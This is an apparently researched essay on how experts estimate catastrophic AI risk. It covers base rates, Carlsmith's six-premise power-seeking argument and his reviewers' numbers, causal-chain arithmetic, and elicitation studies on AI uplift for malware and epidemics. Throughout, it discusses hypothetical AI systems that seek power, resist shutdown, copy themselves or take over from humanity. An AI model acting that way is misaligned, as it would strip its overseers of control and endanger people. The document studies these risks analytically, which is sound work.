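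The first three rows describe the same extinctions, but the rate depends on whether the class of newly arrived intelligent species contains only humans or also the other apes and primates, which have never wiped out another species as far as Freitas-Groff knows. The rate also depends on which species are counted as potential victims. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* counts about 543 vertebrate species known to have disappeared since 1900, compared with 29,400 evaluated, which is less than 2%. Humans resemble the large mammals in body size and slow breeding, which are both sometimes associated with a higher risk of extinction. But humans are also numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything, which lowers the risk.

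The figures in the row for inventions depend heavily on the starting assumption, as they do with Laplace's rule, because no invention has killed everyone. Freitas-Groff also calculated how dangerous such inventions would have to be before humanity's survival so far became less than 1% likely. If inventions are grouped into a few broad categories, each category would need an extinction risk of almost 49%. The list of threatening inventions is too short for our survival to rule out a high risk.

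Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control are higher, from 5% to 60%. The record of other species helps explain the difference, since humans have taken over the land of far more species than they have wiped out. A forecaster who uses the animal comparison should therefore consider human loss of control more likely than human extinction.

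Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering the other with the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Using what humans did to animals as a reference class makes a high estimate easier to reach.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would use none of these classes. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a base rate is useful only to the extent that the past cases arose from a process similar to the one behind the event being forecast. They say animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They conclude that governments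 should not base policy on estimates of AI existential risk.

That is a fair warning against treating any of the numbers above as a measurement. But governments still have to decide what to do, even if they decide to do nothing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about risk management in general, where decision-makers often have only imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement.

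### How far an argument can move someone off a base rate

A base rate is only a starting point, and much of the case for worrying about AI is theoretical. In a well-known version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith argues from several premises that AI systems that seek power could cause a catastrophe. Concerned participants in the 2023 study were willing to give such arguments considerable weight, while the sceptics mostly were not.

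Experience with forecasting gives the sceptics good reason for caution. People who plan large projects tend to imagine how the work will go and end up too optimistic. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes a remedy called reference class forecasting, in which planners look at how similar projects turned out instead of the particular events they have in mind. Freitas-Groff notes that the best forecasters also typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

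Theoretical arguments can be treated as a reference class, and the sceptics think this class has a poor record. Stella, a concerned participant who was asked to summarise the sceptics' view, said that the case for AI risk relies on long lines of reasoning and vague concepts such as "intelligence", without direct evidence, and that arguments like that are often wrong. Blake thought that theories usually fail in reality unless they have a firm basis in something like mathematics.

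The strongest objection to forecasting from a base rate is that it describes the process that produced it and doesn't show when that process changes. Wesley, a concerned participant, compared the situation to a car with a stuck accelerator and no working brakes. The driver has steered safely so far, and someone who forecasts from the past will predict that this continues. Wesley could not say exactly how the driver would die, but was fairly sure it would happen unless somebody fixed the engine. History offers some support. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that a century ago, the idea that nuclear weapons could threaten humanity's existence might have seemed extremely implausible. Counting past wars would not have revealed the danger.

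*Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned against the launch. The shuttle programme had completed 24 flights without losing a crew, so Laplace's rule would have put the chance of disaster on the next at about 4%. The engineers were right to focus on the rubber seals in the boosters instead of that record, but they had already seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. The sceptics ask for similar evidence about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues report that theory rarely persuaded the sceptics, but that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their estimates.

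A person's starting probability may affect their estimate of AI risk more than the weight they give to theory. Suppose two people agree that the theoretical case for AI catastrophe is suggestive but unreliable, and give it a likelihood ratio of only 4. If the first starts from 0.025%, the base rate from applying Laplace's rule to human history, their estimate rises to 0.1%. If the second starts from 6%, the base rate from averaging over the great apes, theirs rises to about 20%. These results are close to the final medians of the two groups in the 2023 study. The participants did not necessarily reason this way, but people can differ this much even if they give theoretical arguments the same weight. To reach 20%, the first person would need a likelihood ratio of about 1,000.

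Distrust of theory does not necessarily lead to a low estimate of risk, either. In a recorded call, Blake said that the world is too complex to unfold as the theories predict. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" and argued that if nobody can predict what will happen, there is no obvious reason to expect people to survive in nearly all of the unpredicted outcomes. The moderator thought the disagreement came down to whether things turn out well or badly by default.

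Wesley's challenge exposes a weakness in the sceptics' position. Someone who sets theory aside and relies on a base rate still has to decide whether AI is more like earlier inventions or a new species, and that decision is a theoretical judgement about AI. The challenge does not show that the default is bad, since people have survived many other upheavals despite their complexity.

### Why a better benchmark does not choose the class

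An AI system with a high benchmark score could be a powerful tool or a powerful rival. The two groups in the 2023 study largely agreed about capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. The groups still disagreed about which past cases such a system would resemble.

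A high capability score has some bearing on the choice of base rate, because the comparison with new species makes little sense until AI is more capable than people. But ability was only part of why humans displaced other animals. Humans also had purposes of their own and took land and food to serve them. The animals had no say in what humans were like, whereas people have some say in how they design AI, which Freitas-Groff gives as a reason the animal record might overstate the risk.

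AI as Normal Technology sets a standard under which observations are useful if they show what kind of process is at work. One such observation is whether AI systems in ordinary use act against their owners' wishes by acquiring resources, copying themselves or avoiding shutdown. Repeated cases would make the comparison with earlier inventions harder to defend. Several years of highly capable systems doing none of these things would weaken the comparison with a new species.

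If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year, it would be hard to keep assuming that change is always slow, but evidence against one side's reference class does not necessarily support the other's. Participants in the 2023 study split almost evenly over whether such growth would make catastrophe more or less likely. Some thought it would be a sign of dangerous AI to come, and others thought it would show that people could control very powerful systems.

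Forecasters might also be able to build up statistics for a narrower class. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often very large ones occur. A good record of incidents in which people lost control of AI systems might one day allow a similar estimate. Freitas-Groff extrapolated from existing AI incidents to one that kills eight billion people and got a probability of at most about 0.1%, but described the method as tenuous and a poor fit. Extrapolation works for asteroids because small and large ones obey the same physics, but an AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over would leave no small failures to count.

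## Causal models of how capability becomes harm

A forecaster who distrusts base rates can write down the steps by which an AI system would cause a catastrophe and give each one a probability. Such causal models are routine in the nuclear industry, where engineers use fault trees to trace an accident back to its possible causes and event trees to follow an initial failure forward to its possible outcomes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes both methods and calls risk modelling for the most advanced AI "nascent" by comparison. People disagree about which steps belong in the model and how likely each one is. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually handle this uncertainty with narrative and scenarios, without explicit probabilities.

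### A chain with five steps

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the method. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | Concerned expert | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system with the necessary capability exists | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| The system, or someone using it, aims at serious harm | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
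| Society responds too late | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| The damage reaches the defined severity | 0.65 | 0.1 | 6.5 |
| **All five** | **about 22%** | **about 0.11%** | **about 208** |

The two nearly agree about capability, with the sceptic rating it slightly more likely, as the median sceptic did in the 2023 study. If a new test removed all remaining doubt about that step, both would set its probability to 1. The concerned expert's estimate would rise to about 25% and the sceptic's to about 0.12%, and the ratio between them would grow slightly, from 208 to 212.

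The sceptic's one-in-a-thousand estimate comes from multiplying four moderate probabilities, though it may sound overconfident on its own. Agreeing on any one of them would not make the two estimates match. Even if the sceptic adopted the expert's 0.65 for severity, where they differ most, the sceptic's estimate would be only 0.78%, about a thirty-third of the expert's.

Capability does affect the later steps, because a stronger system can defeat more safeguards. But a score does not show how much more likely the safeguards are to fail, and the two experts can disagree about that as well.

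### Carlsmith's premises and his reviewers

Carlsmith built a chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written in 2021 for the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. His worry is based on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as power and self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal.

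All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. **It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).**
2. **There are strong incentives to build them (80%).** His main doubt is that collections of specialised systems might do the same work without planning or strategic awareness.
3. **Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).** "Dangerous" here means that a system would seek power in unintended ways. He thinks that training systems against visible power-seeking might go a long way.
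4. **Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).** Smaller failures might prompt people to act before this happens.
5. **The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).** A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and society might recover its grip after damage on that scale.
6. **This loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).** Carlsmith means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so people could survive it.

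Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Twelve reviewers published comments on a draft, and Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and they did not have to calculate these from their answers about the premises. The table shows some of their answers in percent.

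| Reviewer | APS systems possible | Incentives | Safety much harder | $1 trillion damage | Humanity loses power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2 |
| Superforecasters, median | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
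| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, and Thorstad gave almost the same probability that APS systems will be possible by 2070, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of about three million. Most of that gap comes from two premises. They differ by a factor of 750 on whether safe systems are much harder to build, and by a factor of 190 on whether humanity loses power. Thorstad wanted more of a positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that people would lose power permanently. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult and society to respond poorly.

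The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith in each of the first three premises, including the one about capability, and far less confident in the last three. They put the chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power at 5%, compared with his 40%. They also put the chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe at only 40%. That premise is partly an ethical question, so no test of an AI system could settle it.

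Wallace's estimate is low for a different reason. He gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being possible by 2070, but thought they would be fairly dangerous. If such systems appeared tomorrow and nobody changed their other answers, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and Carlsmith's original estimate to about 8%. Thorstad's would barely change, from 0.00002% to 0.00003%.

### Must many things go wrong, or many things go right?

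Another reviewer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to the structure of the argument as well as the numbers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low. He thinks a long series of events is needed for survival, rather than for catastrophe as Carlsmith's premises suggest.

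He set out this view under the username So8res in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), which puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. The post argues that at least three broad things have to go right for people to survive. The world has to be in a state where someone can use AI to prevent disaster, which probably means that the leading developer has years to spare or that all its rivals are cautious. Researchers have to solve alignment, seeing every lethal problem early enough to fix it. The organisation that develops AGI first also has to be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under intense pressure. Each of these contains several further requirements.

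The structure of a causal model can matter more than the probabilities put into it. Suppose there are four safety measures, each with an independent 80% chance of working. If any one of them is enough to prevent disaster, the probability of disaster is 0.16%, because all four must fail. If all four are necessary, the probability is 59%. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) examines this problem with a fault tree. One key uncertainty it identifies is whether the measures needed to make an AI system's goals safe combine through an AND gate or an OR gate.

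The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, take the more hopeful structure and still reach a worrying estimate. In their model, humanity survives if any one of four layers of protection holds:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- people ban the research;
- powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
- people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

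If each layer has a 90% chance of holding when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.01%. At 50% a layer it is about 6%, and at 10% it is about 66%. Each layer is 9 times more likely to fail in the most pessimistic case than in the most optimistic, which makes destruction 6,561 times more likely. These figures cover a few thousand years and count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as destruction, so they are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070.

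Cappelen and colleagues think the most optimistic case is unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. Someone who is 80% sure that science or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful must also be at least 75% sure that humanity would survive such AI to keep the risk from exceeding 5%. One published reply objected that they had not shown that such systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity. In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than humans.

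Lifland's review helps explain why the structure is hard to settle. He thought that asking how people might avoid catastrophe, instead of how they might reach a state where it is very unlikely, leads to risk estimates that are too low and to underrating the problem of having many developers. A safeguard at one company does not protect anyone from a system built by another, and surviving one dangerous system does not mean surviving the next. Survival needs many successes if safety has to hold everywhere and for a long time, but a single early success may be enough if it gives defenders a lasting advantage.

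Soares's list also leaves out a premise. As a commenter called titotal pointed out, it assumes that a rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger replied that human intelligence is a low bar, and gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed some 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go after playing itself for about three days. This is good evidence about Go, but defeating humanity would also require acting in the physical world against people who resist, and that is the step at which the superforecasters' estimates fell.

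### Errors in multiplying the steps

Carlsmith warns that multiplying the probabilities of successive premises can go wrong in several ways. For example, when people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may not properly imagine that the earlier ones have come true, and so treat the premises as more independent than they are.

Suppose that three steps each have a 20% chance of happening. Multiplying gives 0.8%. Now suppose that there is a 20% chance that governments and companies handle AI badly in general, in which case each step has an 80% chance, and otherwise each has a 5% chance. Each step still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of all three is now:

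0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ ≈ 10%

Multiplying the probabilities still works if the forecaster updates at each step. After seeing the first step happen, they should suspect that AI is in bad hands and give the second step 65%. After the second step happens, they should give the third 79%. Multiplying these by the first step's probability gives the same 10%.

Dependence affects chains of successes in the same way. Soares accepts that his requirements are linked through humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. He still expects failure because he thinks humanity's competence is low, and cites the US government's early response to COVID-19.

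The number of premises also affects the estimate. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% cannot give a ten-premise argument more than 35%, however good it is. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' median answers multiply to about 0.2%, while their direct estimate was 1%, although the product of medians need not match the median of individual totals. Carlsmith reformulated his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he considered this a weak check because he was already used to his original numbers. He also points out that some outcomes really do depend on many conditions, which people can miss when they estimate the conclusion directly.

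A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that break one of his premises, and he excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. Lifland's estimate rose from 30% to between 35% and 40% when he counted any existential catastrophe involving AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates outcomes that involve a sudden catastrophe from those that do not, such as people gradually and permanently losing control of their affairs. The five-step chain does not cover this gradual loss, because it can happen without anyone intending harm.

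Omitted routes matter most to people with low estimates. Suppose the two experts in the five-step example had both missed an independent route with a 1% chance. Adding it would raise the concerned expert's estimate from about 22% to 23%, and the sceptic's tenfold, from 0.11% to 1.1%. A sceptic therefore needs good reason to think that every route is unlikely.

A forecaster cannot always treat the routes from capability to harm separately. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that studying them one at a time makes it hard to model how they combine and amplify one another. Closing one route can also open another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted groups, which might make misuse less likely but could also concentrate power among those who keep access.

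### What experts believe about the steps

Few sceptics have published a chain as explicit as Carlsmith's. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that rigorously develops the sceptical position, which mostly appears in interviews and opinion pieces. Researchers have therefore used surveys and transcripts to find out what sceptics think happens between capability and harm.

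In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research, graduate-level or professional experience in AI and found two clusters of beliefs about the steps between capability and harm. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent and tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

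The more sceptical respondents were also less familiar with research on AI safety. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. According to Field's abstract, 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

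Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The survey gives this only modest support. Participants who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety. When Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short articles, three of them warnings about advanced technology, their opinions barely changed.

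The sample has serious limits. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third of the survey. People interested in safety may have been more likely to take part. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field did the study. Their nine published average scores are all multiples of one seventh, allowing for rounding, which suggests the averages come from only seven people.

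*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) used AI language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models broke each argument into premises and labelled each premise as a fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value. The study then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, looking for "root" disagreements, which would remain if the others were resolved.

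| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Optimists and pessimists discussed current facts more than anything else, but those facts made up a much smaller share of their disagreements than of their discussion. One comparison was between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many good AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. LeCun also expects countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks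 that pattern fails when there is no second chance.

On the podcast, the most common pessimistic scenario was a superintelligence pursuing goals that leave no place for humans. Optimists often argued that AI lacks the drives to cause such harm because it is designed rather than evolved. But their most common argument was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Because that is a claim about capability, better measurement could test it, but not the claim about drives.

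Koçak and colleagues studied what guests said publicly to one podcast host. The guests are not a representative sample of experts, and their public statements may differ from their private reasoning. The language models also had to supply steps that speakers left unstated, including about a third of the causal claims. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them, which supports the accuracy of the extraction.

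### Institutions or automated research

Much of the disagreement about gradual arrival concerns how quickly society can respond. Kapoor and Narayanan, the critics of base rates for AI risk, offer one model with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They mainly recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, a defence they consider badly neglected.

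In the five-step chain, slow adoption would keep AI out of many positions where it could do great harm, and resilience would lower the probabilities of the last three steps. The argument is weaker for harms that do not depend on adoption. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model does not have to wait for a hospital or power company to reorganise. Institutions that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to build defences.

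In the competing model, automated research advances faster than institutions can respond. Cappelen and colleagues describe the mechanism, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems that reach roughly human ability can help build better ones, and each improvement speeds up the next. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* applies this worry to policy, arguing that governments following Amodei's proposals would act too late on his own timeline. He expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, yet proposes to begin with transparency laws that would provide evidence for stronger rules later.

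Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* also describes capability advancing far faster than institutions. Its example is from 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours. But the episode also shows how quickly a government can restrict a model when one company controls access to it.

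A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much the difference in speed could matter. Suppose that after a first serious warning, society takes an average of *r* years to put effective defences in place, and AI takes an average of *d* years to become capable of catastrophe. If the defences and the dangerous capability each have a constant chance of arriving at any moment, independently of the other, the probability that the danger comes first is *r* / (*r* + *d*). If *r* is four years, that probability is 20% when *d* is 16 years and 70% when *d* is about 21 months. The sceptic and the concerned expert gave these same probabilities for society responding too late, so a disagreement about speed alone could produce that part of their gap.

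According to *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), both camps think that alignment remains unsolved and that governments should prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement. They still disagree about how much of AI research a machine can take over. A computer can check whether new code runs faster, but choosing which experiment is worth running is open-ended. If people still had to do half of the work at their present speed, instantly automating the other half would only double the pace of research. If they had to do only a hundredth of it, the pace could rise a hundredfold.

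## What experts conclude when given the same capability level

Researchers can find out how much of experts' disagreement about AI risk comes from differing views of capability by holding capability fixed. They ask a panel to suppose that an AI system has passed a certain test, then ask each member how likely a particular harm would be. If the members disagree about risk mainly because they disagree about what AI can do, their answers should be close together.

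### How structured elicitation works

The more formal of these studies use structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

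Each expert first writes down an estimate alone, so that a confident speaker cannot influence the others' first estimates. This does not help if the experts have all relied on the same mistaken source.

The experts then see one another's estimates and reasons. In a variant called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), they also talk, but they do not have to reach a consensus. Feedback cannot supply evidence that nobody on the panel has, but it is good at catching misunderstandings. In one 2025 workshop, an expert who had answered 75% when everyone else answered between 25% and 35% lowered the estimate to 30% after the discussion.

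Next, the experts revise their estimates. If the estimates move closer together, readers cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the experts learned something from one another or deferred to the majority.

Finally, the researchers combine the answers. Giving every expert equal weight lets errors in opposite directions cancel out, but leaves any error that the experts share. In 1991 Roger Cooke published an alternative that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with checkable answers. This can reduce the influence of overconfident people, provided that skill on the checkable questions carries over to the question being studied. Nobody can confirm that it does for catastrophic AI risk because, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out, the events have not happened.

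### From hacking puzzles to working malware

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave cybersecurity experts a shared starting probability as well as a shared test result. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The experts read descriptions of five puzzles, from easiest to hardest. For each puzzle, they assumed it was the hardest an AI system could solve, and estimated the chance that a criminal group using that system would succeed in creating malware to attack a large company. The researchers told everyone that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters.

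The panel worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle to read, estimate, discuss and revise. The table shows the final estimates, from seven experts for the two easiest puzzles and five for the others.

| Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% to 29% | 25.5% to 30% |
| 42 minutes | 35% to 45% | 27% to 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32% to 45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55% to 60% | 33% |
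| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% to 75% | 38% |

Every final estimate was above the 25% baseline, so the experts agreed that such a system would help the criminals, but they disagreed about how much. For the hardest puzzle, Group B's estimate of 38% multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, while Group A's estimates multiply them by 7 to 9. Different priors cannot explain this gap, because everyone had the same baseline.

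Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a system that could solve hard problems. Group B reasoned that the puzzles are isolated challenges, whereas developing real malware involves many connected problems at once. It also thought few criminals would know how to use an AI system well.

Discussion reduced disagreement within each group but could increase it between the groups. For the puzzle that took the fastest team about four hours, Group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% at first and from 55% to 60% at the end. Both members of Group B settled on 33%. The gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Combining the answers would have hidden the disagreement between the groups. For the hardest puzzle, the equally weighted average of the five final estimates is 58%, more than 11 points away from any expert's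 answer.

Some of the spread may come from the wording of the question. The experts asked how well defended the target was, and whether the AI system could solve the puzzle once or every time. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were making slightly different assumptions, but still concluded that building more puzzles of this kind would not help. They recommended uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a realistic task with AI than without it.

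The same research group later had nine cybersecurity experts estimate every part of a ransomware attack on a smaller company: the number of attackers, how often each would try, the chance of success at each step and the damage (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), says that mapping capability directly to risk would be preferable and describes expert judgement as an intermediate step.

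The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The quantity estimates also spread further apart as the AI system's assumed capability increased, but the probability estimates did not. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The model multiplies the quantities together, so if two experts agree on the chance of success but differ by a factor of three on each of the three quantities, their estimates of total damage differ by a factor of 27.

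Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. Some experts with unusual views were therefore about as confident as those in the middle, so confidence would be a poor guide to whose answer deserves more weight.

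Two experts' answers did not fit the usual pattern. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and the researchers suspect that this expert ignored the baseline. The other gave the same estimate for every level of capability.

They also tried replacing the experts with an AI model playing five cybersecurity specialists. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. In two of nine attack scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that current AI lowers the expected damage. They reasoned partly that AI tools can mislead attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow ones, which lowers the average by removing the small chance of very heavy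 damage. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI would reduce the risk.

### Faster AI research and its effects on society

In August 2025 METR, which measures how well AI systems do long tasks on their own, published a pilot survey on the automation of AI research. It worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which had also run the 2023 study of concerned and sceptical forecasters. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. Unlike the cybersecurity experts, they had no common baseline.

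The first question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

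| Supposed result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

When experts and superforecasters supposed that AI could do month-long projects, most of the difference between their median estimates disappeared. The ratio of the experts' odds to the superforecasters' fell from 2.9 to 1.2, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their estimates.

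Other test results were less useful. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027. One participant also doubted that the benchmark captured novelty and open-ended planning. Participants were also told to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The experts among them then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

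The second set of questions was about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, so the experts' odds were more than 40 times as high.

This gap remained even when both groups supposed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. They raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' estimates stayed very low. As in the earlier worked update, the groups read the evidence in much the same way but started from very different priors.

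The participants' comments suggest that they were also imagining different scenarios. The survey fixed the speed of progress but left each participant to decide what kind of AI would produce it. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

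The measurement of month-long projects resolved much of the disagreement about AI research, but the disagreement about effects on society began at a later step in the causal chain. METR calls the results only suggestive. The experts were not representative of people who work on AI, some seem to have interpreted the definitions differently, and individual answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

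### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

In a larger study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They asked how better large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people.

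In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. Participants then considered 13 hypothetical capabilities that tests might reveal in early 2026. One was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. On that assumption, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

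This similarity is surprising after the wide gap in METR's survey, and suggests that superforecasters do not always give lower estimates than domain experts. METR chose its experts partly for their experience in forecasting AI, and people who take up that work may expect more from AI than biologists do. The epidemic question was also narrower and involved more familiar causal steps.

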